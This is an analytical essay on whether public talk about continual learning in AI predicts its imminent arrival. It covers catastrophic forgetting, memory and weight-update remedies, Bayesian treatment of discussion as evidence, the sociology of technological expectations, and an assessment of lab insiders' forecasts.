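# Whether public discussion of an AI capability predicts its imminent arrival

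## Continual learning and the argument from public talk

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to learn and retain new skills and facts from experience after its release, without losing what it could do before. People do this all their lives, but large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not. A model that spends an hour working with someone generally starts the next conversation without anything it learned in that hour.

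From the middle of 2025, AI researchers and commentators talked about this gap more and more. Some listeners inferred that a solution might be close, because so many people had turned to the problem and some at the leading companies sounded relaxed about it. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that after two members of the AI company Anthropic made hopeful remarks, people online wondered whether its researchers knew something the rest of the field did not.

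The case of continual learning raises the more general question of whether public discussion of an AI capability predicts its imminent arrival. "Imminent" here means within about two years. "Arrival" can mean a first demonstration, a working product, human-level performance or wide use, and these can be years apart. Two people who disagree about when continual learning will arrive may just have different stages in mind.

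### Why a released model stops learning

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs are useful. A large language model has billions of weights, which store everything it retains from training, from French grammar to the tendency to answer politely.

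Developers adjust the weights in several rounds before release and then freeze them, so telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights. There are good reasons to freeze them. Malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, as Transformer notes, and even well-meaning users would in time erode its original training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay posted online in January 2026, points out that companies save money by serving many customers at once from one shared set of weights, and would lose that saving if each customer had separate weights. The abstract of a 2025 conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, adds that many techniques for evaluating models and making them behave as intended assume a single, unchanging model.

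The oldest obstacle to continual learning is forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. They first trained it on the 17 sums that add one to a digit or a digit to one, until it got every answer right. Then they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with two, and kept testing it on the first set. Within five rounds, the share of correct answers on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network answered none of the first set correctly.

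French compares the result with an earlier experiment in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", say) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually, unlike the network's. The network's collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, happens because it uses one set of weights for everything. One can picture a trained network as a point in a space with a dimension for every weight, where all the learned answers come out right. Training on the twos moves the network to another point, where the twos come out right, but nothing in that training keeps it near the points where the ones still do. Even a short move can ruin the earlier answers. Engineers can't simply remove the sharing, because it also allows a network to handle cases it has never met.

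Modern models seem to forget less than McCloskey and Cohen's did. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) observes that developers train language models in stages on very different material, which could hardly work if each stage wiped out the one before. He credits the models' size and broad initial training, but does not claim that the problem has gone away. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more, so the matter is less settled than either account suggests. Frozen weights were still the norm in November 2026, when The Rio Times found it newsworthy that a model described in a preprint had edited some of its own weights, for small gains on maths problems (*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026).

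### A correction on Monday

Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to draft its sales summaries. On Monday the assistant counts returned goods as sales. The manager explains that the firm subtracts returns from the month of the original sale because the sales team's bonuses depend on it. The assistant gets this right for the rest of the session, but when she opens a new session on Tuesday, it counts returns as sales again. The assistant is working normally. Its weights haven't changed since Monday, and the new session doesn't include the conversation in which she explained the rule.

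The first remedy is to keep Monday's conversation in the text the model reads, either by continuing it on Tuesday or by pasting it into a new conversation. Monday afternoon went well because of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or instructions in the text it is currently reading, with no change to its weights; *Panini* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, defines it similarly. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, holds roughly a 300-page book, and the largest windows hold one or two million tokens. When the window fills up, some products compress the conversation into a summary, which loses details. A summary of Monday's conversation might keep the manager's rule about returns but omit the remark about bonuses. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay is discussed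 below, complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

A second remedy is external memory, meaning notes, files or databases that a system writes and later rereads while its weights stay fixed. On Monday the assistant saves a line about returns, and on Tuesday the software loads it. Most chat products now do something like this. The manager can read, correct or delete the note, which *Panini* treats as a main advantage. But *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, describes stores in which poor entries accumulate and retrieval fetches mostly stale documents. If the firm changes its returns policy and nobody removes the old note, the assistant may keep following it.

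A note can also record only what someone has managed to put into words. Patel asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never touched the instrument. Written notes would preserve a rule about returns, but probably not a feel for which figures this manager wants to see first and which she regards as padding.

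The third remedy is to change the weights. The developer turns Monday's exchange into training examples and trains the model a little more. On Tuesday the assistant needs no note, and it may even handle cancelled orders correctly, though nobody mentioned them. Training is attractive because it can generalise like this, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that it risks catastrophic forgetting and that the changes it makes to the weights are hard to edit, roll back or delete. One correction also provides very little training data. If the developer changes the shared weights, every other customer gets this firm's bonus rule, while a separate copy for the firm costs money to store and run. Low-rank adaptation cuts that cost by training only a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model, though Transformer reports that it works better for modest adjustments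 than for new skills.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper on testing such systems, uses θₙ for the weights after n steps of experience and sₙ for whatever the system stores outside them. In-context learning and rereading notes leave the weights unchanged (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ), so only s carries the experience forward, whereas further training changes θ.

Researchers disagree about whether learning that leaves a model's weights unchanged counts as continual learning. Transformer treats learning as fundamentally a matter of updating weights, and compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post from early 2026, argues nearly the opposite, that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The *Overhang* essay takes a position between the two. Its author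 accepts that notes work well, but suspects that in-context learning only recombines ideas the model already has, whereas changing the weights might build new ones.

The definition of continual learning determines what is still to come. Someone who counts notes as continual learning can say that a crude version was already a working product in 2025, while someone who requires changes to the model's weights would say that no leading model had it.

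### How the subject became prominent

Researchers had worked on continual learning for decades with little notice outside their field. The wider debate began on 2 June 2025, when Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Patel's site lists the essay first among his top posts.

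Patel based his case on over a hundred hours, by his own estimate, of trying to get language models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts or picking out clips. He rated them five out of ten, and they did not improve with use. A human editor who starts at that level gets better by noticing small things and learning what the audience likes, but whatever a model had picked up about his preferences was lost at the end of each session. He called this a "huge huge problem", and it led him to expect AGI later than many of his guests did. He thought that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away, and he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work.

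Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he agreed with most of Patel's essay, but he still put his median forecast at the end of 2028 because he expected AI systems that code better than any human to speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly agreed with Patel on when dramatic change would come but thought that some other weakness usually held the models back first. In August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that continual learning might prove easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel in a November appearance on Patel's podcast.

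By January 2026, continual learning had also become an argument for expecting AGI sooner. The *Overhang* essay begins with Patel's reason for expecting AGI later, then reviews recent research on updating a model's weights during use. It concludes that AGI may arrive sooner than people expect if the methods scale and no other major obstacle appears. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, held a third view. He thought continual learning was a tempting puzzle for researchers, but that simply building bigger systems would produce something indistinguishable from it.

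Within eight months, people had used continual learning to argue that AGI was further off, that it was nearer, and that continual learning hardly mattered. A count of mentions of the term would have risen with each of these arguments. Patel alone gave reasons for both pessimism and optimism, since he also thought that a solution would make the models enormously more valuable. In a follow-up that December, he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

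In his June essay, he also predicted that the public would see a broken early version of continual learning well before one that matched a person, because companies have every incentive to release improvements quickly. He expected plenty of warning, but from products rather than from public discussion.

### The inference in four premises

People rarely spell out the full argument that public talk about continual learning points to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far more capable within months or less. The argument needs four premises.

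1. Discussion of continual learning has surged, with a marked rise in papers, interviews, posts or press within a year or two.
2. Such a surge is likelier if a breakthrough is near than if it is not.
3. The breakthrough in question would be learning of a human kind, and not merely better note-taking or slower forgetting.
4. Learning of that kind would bring a fast takeoff.

The first claim is the easiest to grant. Lampinen wrote in May 2026 of a "surge of interest", and VentureBeat's *Four AI research trends enterprise teams should watch in 2026* (2025) had listed continual learning first. These are impressions rather than counts, but they fit the run of essays and interviews since Patel's. The second claim is somewhat intuitive, because the people closest to a breakthrough would hear of it first and might let something slip. But people also talk about a problem because it is hindering them,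 as Patel did.

The third premise sets a high standard. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from whatever it encountered, work out what problem it was solving, and learn new things without overwriting what it already knew. Lampinen thinks the widest remaining gap is in learning that builds on itself, the way a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster. A method could greatly reduce forgetting without meeting Liu's requirements or closing the gap Lampinen describes. The fourth premise concerns what happens after success, and a reader could accept the other three and still reject it.

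The next section covers when discussion counts as evidence, including the kinds of talk that premise 1 groups together and the logic of premise 2. The five sections after that cover the evidence on premise 2: predictions by people inside the laboratories, rumours and silence, capabilities that came early, capabilities that came late, and large samples of forecasts. Premise 3 depends on how far continual learning had come by the end of 2026, and premise 4 depends on whether its arrival would bring a fast takeoff.

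## When discussion counts as evidence

People use "discussion" of an AI capability to mean complaints that it is missing, published partial results, dated forecasts, claims that someone has already achieved it, and even silence where one would expect talk. These bear very differently on whether the capability will arrive soon. People who predict arrival from the amount of public discussion treat them all as a single quantity, and a count of mentions adds most of them together.

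### Five kinds of discussion

In his June 2025 essay, Patel mostly described a missing capability, continual learning. The essay is good evidence that continual learning had not arrived in any form he could use, but poor evidence about when it would, because people complain about problems whether a solution is one year away or thirty. A wave of complaints about continual learning probably does reflect progress on other abilities, since an employer only minds that an assistant never learns once the assistant is good enough to employ.

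A published partial result is easier to judge, because readers can compare what the system did with what the capability requires. The self-editing model that The Rio Times covered made small gains on maths problems, which is far short of remembering a firm's rule about returned goods and understanding the reason for it. Published results also tend to make systems look better than they are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the report; language models drafted most of its text and the researchers checked it. The researchers also note that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style before entering it in a public ranking, and that this version differed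 substantially from the one Meta released.

Sholto Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution in 2026 shows what he believes. Its value as evidence depends on what he has seen, how well he judges such things, and what he or his employer gains from sounding confident. Because the prediction has a date, readers can later check whether it came true, though they may disagree about whether a solution is "satisfying". Over time, they can use dated forecasts to judge a forecaster's record, but they can't do this with complaints, which don't predict anything.

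Outsiders can in principle immediately test a claim that someone has already demonstrated an AI capability. If the claim holds up, the capability has been demonstrated at least once. Until someone tests it, the claim may be very weak evidence. In late January 2026, a social network called Moltbook, apparently populated by more than a million AI agents, drew public attention. Security researchers then found that people were directing much of the activity, as Sarma and colleagues recount. Vague claims are harder to test. When OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex that February as its first model "instrumental in creating itself", the word "instrumental" could have meant anything from fixing bugs to designing the training.

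Silence is on the list because researchers sometimes stop publishing on a subject when it becomes commercially valuable. They also stop when they lose interest, so the section on rumours and leaks covers when silence is evidence.

### Four stages of arrival

A forecast also needs a definite event to be a forecast of. For any capability, one can separate four.

- **First demonstration:** a system shows the capability at all, perhaps only in a laboratory and under favourable conditions.
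- **Working product:** people outside the developer can use the capability for real tasks.
- **Human-level performance:** the system does the thing about as well as a competent person, across the ordinary range of situations.
- **Wide use:** a large share of the people and firms who could benefit from the capability rely on it.

The stages don't have to come in this order. Patel, for example, expects a broken early version of continual learning, which would be a working product well before performance reached human level.

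Suppose someone forecasts that "continual learning will arrive in 2026", and that December a company demonstrates a model that learns a firm's rules over a month of work and keeps them. But the model costs too much to sell and learns more slowly than a new employee. The forecaster was right about the first demonstration and wrong about the other three stages. If she never said which stage she meant, she and her critics can honestly disagree about whether the forecast came true.

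Two forecasters can also seem to disagree when they don't. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the capability exists, people deploy it, and society begins to change. In their example, an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

The gaps between stages can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing in which productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will be so slow, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around it, and even a five-year gap matters a lot when "imminent" means within two years.

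### How far a surge should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. In its odds form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are another way to write a probability, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds one would give before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds one would give after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

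The claim here is that a breakthrough is near, and the evidence is a surge in discussion. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, so the numbers that follow are illustrative. If the prior probability is 10%, and a surge has a probability of 0.8 when a breakthrough is near and 0.4 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. The surge then raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%.

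The same calculation is perhaps easier to follow with counts. If ten of a hundred research topics are close to a breakthrough, and discussion surges in eight of those ten and in 36 of the other ninety, then 44 topics have a surge. Eight of those 44, again about 18%, are close to a breakthrough. A surge nearly doubles the probability from 10%, but a breakthrough is still unlikely.

The 0.4, the probability of a surge in discussion when no breakthrough is near, matters as much as the 0.8 but is harder to estimate. Estimating it requires a list of topics that people discussed intensely and that then went nowhere, and those are easy to forget. People who remember only the breakthroughs that followed excited talk will conclude that the talk was a sign. To raise a 10% prior to even odds, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9. If a surge has a probability of 0.8 when a breakthrough is near, it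 would need a probability below 0.09 when one is not, which seems implausible in a field where people talk so much about so many things.

How strongly a surge in discussion counts as evidence depends mostly on what people are saying, because different kinds of discussion should have different likelihood ratios. An outsider's complaint that something is missing probably has a ratio near 1, since it is about as likely whether or not the capability is close. A complaint from someone who would know of a solution may have a ratio below 1, which would make it slight evidence against a breakthrough. A demonstration that outsiders have repeated could have a ratio in the hundreds, because it would hardly ever happen if the capability were far away.

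### Independent signals and repeated ones

Several weak signals can together change a forecast substantially if they are independent. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and then sees an interview, a paper and a company's job advertisements, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratios multiply to 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 9 and the probability to about 47%.

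The ratios can be multiplied only if learning of one signal would not make another seem more likely to someone who already knew whether a breakthrough was near. If the interview, the paper and the advertisements all go back to the same remark by the same researcher, the paper and the advertisements would have appeared whether or not the remark was true. Their ratios are therefore 1, and the probability stays at 18%.

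Real cases mostly fall between these. The general rule is to estimate the probability of the second signal given the first, both if a breakthrough is near and if it is not. For example, once the interview is out, a paper on the same theme might have a probability of 0.9 if a breakthrough is near and 0.75 if it is not, which gives a ratio of 1.2. If the third signal's ratio is also 1.2, the combined ratio is 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.88.

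| What the forecaster sees (illustrative) | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1 | 10% |
| One surge | 2 | 18% |
| Three signals that repeat one source | 2 | 18% |
| Three partly dependent signals | 2.88 | 24% |
| Three independent signals | 8 | 47% |

The public comments about continual learning seem partly dependent on one another. Several of the people commenting were answering Patel or taking up his argument, and Amodei and Douglas work at the same company. Some of these people surely had information of their own, but counting their comments as six or seven separate signals would be a mistake.

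Even the quantitative evidence on AI progress has this problem. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public records on 62 AI systems. Of the 71 measurements in those records, 52 came from a single programme at METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Sixteen sources contributed at least one measurement. Costa squared each source's share of the measurements and added up the squares, which gave 0.542. The inverse of that sum is 1.85, so the measurements were about as concentrated as if they had come equally from two sources.

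The figure of 1.85 needs some care because it measures only how the record divides among sources. The 52 measurements of different models contain more information than one measurement repeated 52 times, but if METR's choice of tasks were misleading, all 52 would mislead in a similar way. Costa's paper is also a single-author preprint, and he says his sample is not a census.

Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier AGI dates in expert surveys, prediction markets and computer models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. This is inconsistent with their statements elsewhere in the report that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and that a few influential models shape expectations across research, industry and government. People who answer surveys or trade on prediction markets may well have read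 about those models. The agreement between methods is still evidence, but probably weaker than three independent findings would be.

### How long people talk before anything happens

Many of the capabilities people have discussed did eventually arrive, but this doesn't show that a 10% prior on imminent arrival is too low, because people can discuss a capability for a very long time before it arrives.

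Suppose that people discuss a topic for ten years on average and that half of all topics eventually arrive. If ten new topics come up each year, about a hundred are under discussion at any time. Ten drop out of discussion each year, five because they arrived and five because people gave up on them. So about 5% of the topics under discussion arrive in any one year, and about 10% within two years.

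Suppose a commentator predicts each January that a capability will arrive within two years. If it arrives at the end of the tenth year, he was wrong eight times and right twice. If he makes the same prediction for ten years about a capability that never arrives, he is wrong all ten times. Across both cases, two of his twenty predictions were right, which is 10% again, even though half the capabilities arrived.

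The 10% prior in the earlier example is therefore roughly what these assumptions give, and it already accounts for people discussing the topic. Only a surge, meaning more discussion than such topics usually get, can justify raising it. Raising it because "everyone is talking about it" risks counting the same fact twice.

The result changes greatly if discussion starts only two years before a capability arrives. Suppose ten new topics come up each year and each is discussed for two years, after which half arrive and half disappear. Then only twenty topics are under discussion at any time, and five of them arrive each year, a yearly rate of 25%. Half of the topics under discussion arrive within two years, so public discussion would be a strong warning.

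In a messier case, successful topics take two years to arrive and failed ones are discussed for eighteen. The average is still ten years and the yearly rate is still 5%, because out of every 100 topics under discussion, 90 are failures and only 10 will arrive, five of them within a year. But a topic's age now matters a great deal, because half of the topics less than two years old will arrive within two years and none of the older ones will.

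It is hard to decide when discussion of continual learning began. The topic is old and has long failed to arrive if we count from the 1989 experiment, but it is young if we count from Patel's essay. Neither date is obviously right. Modern language models have changed both the problem and the means of attacking it, but a surge of public attention doesn't make an old problem new. The large samples considered later give evidence on how long technologies stay under discussion and how many arrive.

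### Why talk and arrival might go together

The likelihood ratio depends on how public discussion of a capability is connected to its arrival. There are broadly three possible connections, and more than one can hold at once.

Public discussion of a capability may reflect progress toward it. Researchers get encouraging results, then sound more optimistic in interviews, publish more and hire more people. The people who read meaning into the remarks from Anthropic had this connection in mind. If it is the main one, more discussion is evidence of progress that outsiders cannot see, and should raise one's estimate that the capability will arrive soon.

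Discussion and progress may both result from a third cause. A large increase in AI investment pays for more researchers, who make more progress and write more papers and posts on every AI topic. A surge in discussion of one capability is then weak evidence that it will arrive soon, unless the surge outpaces the growth in discussion of AI as a whole. A rival's paper can also prompt both new work and new commentary, in which case anyone who has read the paper learns little more from counting posts about it.

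A famous essay can cause a surge in discussion even when there has been little progress. Suppose that after an essay like Patel's, the probability of a surge is 0.9 if a breakthrough is near and 0.85 if it is not, because people would argue about the essay either way. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, which raises a 10% prior only to about 10.5%. An ordinary explanation for a surge removes most of its value as evidence, but it gives no reason to go below the prior.

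The third possibility is that discussion helps bring the capability about by attracting money and researchers. Sociologists have studied this since at least the early 1990s, when Harro van Lente was among the first to write about it. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial he co-wrote, takes its title from the name of the field. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* traces the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton, who observed in 1948 that predicting a bank's collapse can cause it, because depositors who believe the prediction withdraw their money.

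With new technology the process is slower. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle of promises and requirements. It starts with a promise, often vague. Those who accept the promise ask for something more specific, and that requirement justifies a protected space, such as a funded project, where researchers can work without having to show a profit yet. The results support the next promise, and after several rounds the gap between promise and reality may narrow. For continual learning, the promise might be an assistant that learns like an employee, and the first requirement might be a model that learns a thousand new facts without scoring worse on old tests. A team could meet that requirement and still be far from building such an assistant.

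Promises about a technology matter most before there is anything to sell. *A Sociology of Expectations* makes this point about technologies whose practical value is unproven but whose backers must keep investing. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown says more bluntly that talking up biotechnology brings in money from funding agencies and investors.

The best-known success is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. According to Sarma and colleagues, it became an industry plan. Companies expected their competitors to maintain that pace and invested to keep up, and the industry's association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

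But promises also draw money and researchers into dead ends. Borup and Konrad report that expectations in some fields, such as biotechnology and information technology, grow, collapse more or less suddenly and stop coordinating people's work. This can happen several times in the same field. Joly writes that gene therapy's failure to deliver led both regulators and academics to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole. A forecaster who had read the investment in gene therapy as a sign that it would soon succeed would have been badly misled, at least about the period Joly describes.

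A promise can even delay a capability's arrival by drawing support away from the approach that would have worked. In Joly's account, the molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops were eager to present ordinary plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Approaches that nobody supports early on become what he calls dead options, because only the favoured technology keeps improving through use. If AI companies all funded work on updating weights and the better route turned out to be external memory, or the reverse, excitement about continual learning could delay it.

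Merton's bank is also a rather special case because it fails if enough people believe it will, whatever else is true. Belief that catastrophic forgetting will be solved can attract funding for research, but it cannot ensure that a solution exists. Moore's Law is closer to the AI case, but the chip industry already had a steadily improving technology and needed coordinated investment to continue. The self-fulfilling effect is probably strongest for working products and wide use, which depend heavily on money and shared plans, and weakest for a first demonstration that needs a new idea.

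Modest and uncertain visions of the future can give a project momentum too, as Gardner, Samuel and Williams found in *Sociology of low expectations*, a study of a pioneering clinical team that treated children and young people with deep brain stimulation. Patel's gloomy essay may have led more researchers to work on continual learning than a cheerful one would have. If so, it made an eventual solution somewhat more likely, but new researchers need time to produce results, so the effect would be smaller over the next two years than over the next ten.

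## Predictions by people inside the laboratories

Sholto Douglas, an employee of a leading AI company, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Short of a demonstration, a dated prediction from an insider is about the best evidence a forecaster can get from public discussion. But other people have repeated some insiders' remarks, including his, in firmer terms than the originals.

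### What the insiders said

Dario Amodei made his hopeful remark on the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025. Fortune (2025) gives the same date, but Transformer wrongly places the remark in August. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, read him Patel's complaint about the "huge, huge problem" and called the gap a glaring liability. Amodei answered that there is "maybe some evidence" that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems", according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). Transformer quoted the sentence without the "maybe".

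Amodei gave reasons but no date. He said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but that reinforcement learning had overcome it. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and its successes shape its weights. He also argued that AI could do a great deal without continual learning, just as ten million Nobel-winning biologists who couldn't absorb new information would still make a lot of breakthroughs. And he saw no reason why a context window couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. A listener could conclude either that Anthropic was close to a solution or that it didn't need one.

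Douglas went further in December, saying on the No Priors podcast that continual learning would "probably" be solved in a satisfying way the next year. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) quotes someone who called this forecast the most consequential statement from inside the laboratories since Amodei's claims about AGI. Both gu-log and Transformer left out "probably", which could mean anything from 55% to 95%. Douglas also didn't say who would solve continual learning, or whether a laboratory result would count as solving it.

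Some people also credit Google DeepMind with a forecast of continuous learning by 2026, but it is hard to find anyone there who made it. *AI's Leap to Continuous Learning by 2026*, an article on a news aggregator, attributes the prediction to the company's researchers but names none of them. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts three major AI trends for 2026* covers a talk in which Hassabis named three trends: models that handle several media, interactive video worlds and more reliable agents. In January he said at Davos that Google was exploring whether models could go on learning "out in the wild", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), but that does not imply that the capability is imminent.

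Other researchers were more cautious. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed the lack of continual learning among the faults of current AI agents on Patel's podcast on 17 October 2025, and thought it would take about a decade to work through them all. Transformer also quotes him as saying that the field is only "three or four or five" big papers away from continual learning. The two estimates are compatible if each paper takes a couple of years. Ilya Sutskever told Patel on 25 November that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do, which he called a fundamental problem.

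A post on Google's research blog gave a more optimistic picture of progress than its lead researcher, Ali Behrouz, did when questioned. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented a new way of building models to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. When an investor asked Behrouz how far this went towards continual learning, he said that it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

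In 2026 the heads of the companies mostly talked about continual learning without giving a year for it. In February Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that some people consider this research area one of the most important barriers, and he worried about the safety problems it would bring. According to *Demis Hassabis* (Toby's Guide, 2026), Hassabis still counted continual learning, memory and long-term reasoning among the unsolved problems in April, and put AGI at around 2030.

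The most detailed statement to come out in the second half of the year came from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who had made it to investors in May. In elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a Chinese outlet's collection of 52 remarks from the meeting, he calls continual learning the next step after agents. He says that a model without it would not deserve to be called next-generation, but that nobody in the world has yet found a good method. The collection's editors warn that some of the wording may differ from the original. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that a firm that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for a fuller record of the meeting. DeepSeek had not officially confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

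### What insiders know, and why they might sound hopeful anyway

The best reason to listen to people inside the laboratories is that they see results before anyone else. When Kantrowitz asked why Claude was so good at writing code, Amodei replied that Anthropic didn't talk about it externally. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an August 2026 monologue on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally since February and released it in June. Its employees therefore knew what the model could do about four months before most of the public did.

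A four-month head start helps a lot in forecasting the next product, but much less in forecasting a discovery nobody has made yet. Researchers also see early experiments that might lead to a product in a year or two, but many fail, and the people running them are not always the best judges of which will. Douglas's forecast covered the following twelve months, so he may have based it on something he had seen working. He may also have been extrapolating, as Amodei did when he compared continual learning with reasoning.

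The first reason to discount insiders' predictions is their financial interest. Anthropic had raised a little under $20 billion by July 2025, by Amodei's figures, and his pitch to investors included a claim to know better than others how to improve models. Liang was also talking to investors, and DeepSeek later completed its first outside fundraising at a valuation of about $52 billion, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Liang's admission that nobody had a good method is more believable because he made it to people he wanted money from, though an unsolved problem is also a good reason to fund research.

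Companies also compete for researchers, who like to work where they expect breakthroughs. Amodei said that many of his employees had turned down offers from Meta because they believed in Anthropic's mission. People who choose an employer this way are probably more optimistic about its research than equally informed people elsewhere, and their optimism can be sincere.

Amodei's remark is also weak evidence because he was answering a criticism of his product. A chief executive in that position will probably call the problem manageable whether a solution is six months or ten years away, so the likelihood ratio of such an answer can't be far above 1. Douglas's forecast is better evidence because he could easily have left out the year.

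How outsiders came to hear of a forecast also affects how much evidence it provides. Suppose that twenty researchers at leading companies often speak in public, and that each has a 15% chance of making a bold forecast if a breakthrough is near and a 5% chance if it isn't. For one researcher picked in advance, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a bold forecast from her would raise a 10% prior to 25%. But people noticed Douglas because he made the forecast, so the relevant chance is that at least one of the twenty would make one. If they decide independently, that chance is 96% when a breakthrough is near and 64% when it isn't. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises only to about 14%. With a hundred speakers, the ratio would be almost exactly 1.

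The number of insiders who make such forecasts would be more informative. With the same invented figures, one would expect three of the twenty to predict a breakthrough if it were near, and one if it were not.

### Two forecasts that came due

In March 2025 Amodei made a forecast about programming at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) describes it as a prediction that AI would write 90% of all software code by the end of the year. In mid-January 2026 the Centre listed it among failed predictions, alongside Elon Musk's prediction that chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025 and Sam Altman's that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce. An article about failed predictions is not a fair sample, because it leaves out the forecasts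 that came true.

Amodei's forecast is also hard to check, because nobody measures all the world's code. The available figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own code. In July 2025 Amodei said that a Claude model had written most of the company's code or had at least been involved in writing it, which is a much looser test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure does not confirm that the share had reached 90%, even at a company that makes AI for programmers and five months after the deadline.

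But Anthropic also says that the figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025. The forecast was more than salesmanship, because it anticipated a very fast change in programming, at least at that company. Amodei was largely right about the direction of the change but wrong about its date and breadth. If insiders' forecasts about continual learning err in the same way, a capability predicted for 2026 might arrive a year or more late and in fewer places than expected.

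OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself measured whether it had met the goal. Help Net Security reported that people had still needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully.

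OpenAI's announcement may well be accurate, but it is weaker evidence for outsiders than an independent test would be. Unlike a forecast, a goal is also something the company can move staff and computing power towards, and the company can decide afterwards what counts as success. In a 2025 livestream, Altman announced OpenAI's next goal, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The word "true" will need a definition, preferably one written beforehand by someone outside the company. Likewise, the first claim that a continual-learning product is satisfying will come from the company that releases it.

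### Judging companies by what they pay for

Patel has suggested watching what the laboratories do instead of what their staff say. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he points out that they spend heavily on teaching models one skill after another. Companies exist to build reinforcement-learning environments, where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that billions of dollars go to doctors and other experts for questions and example answers.

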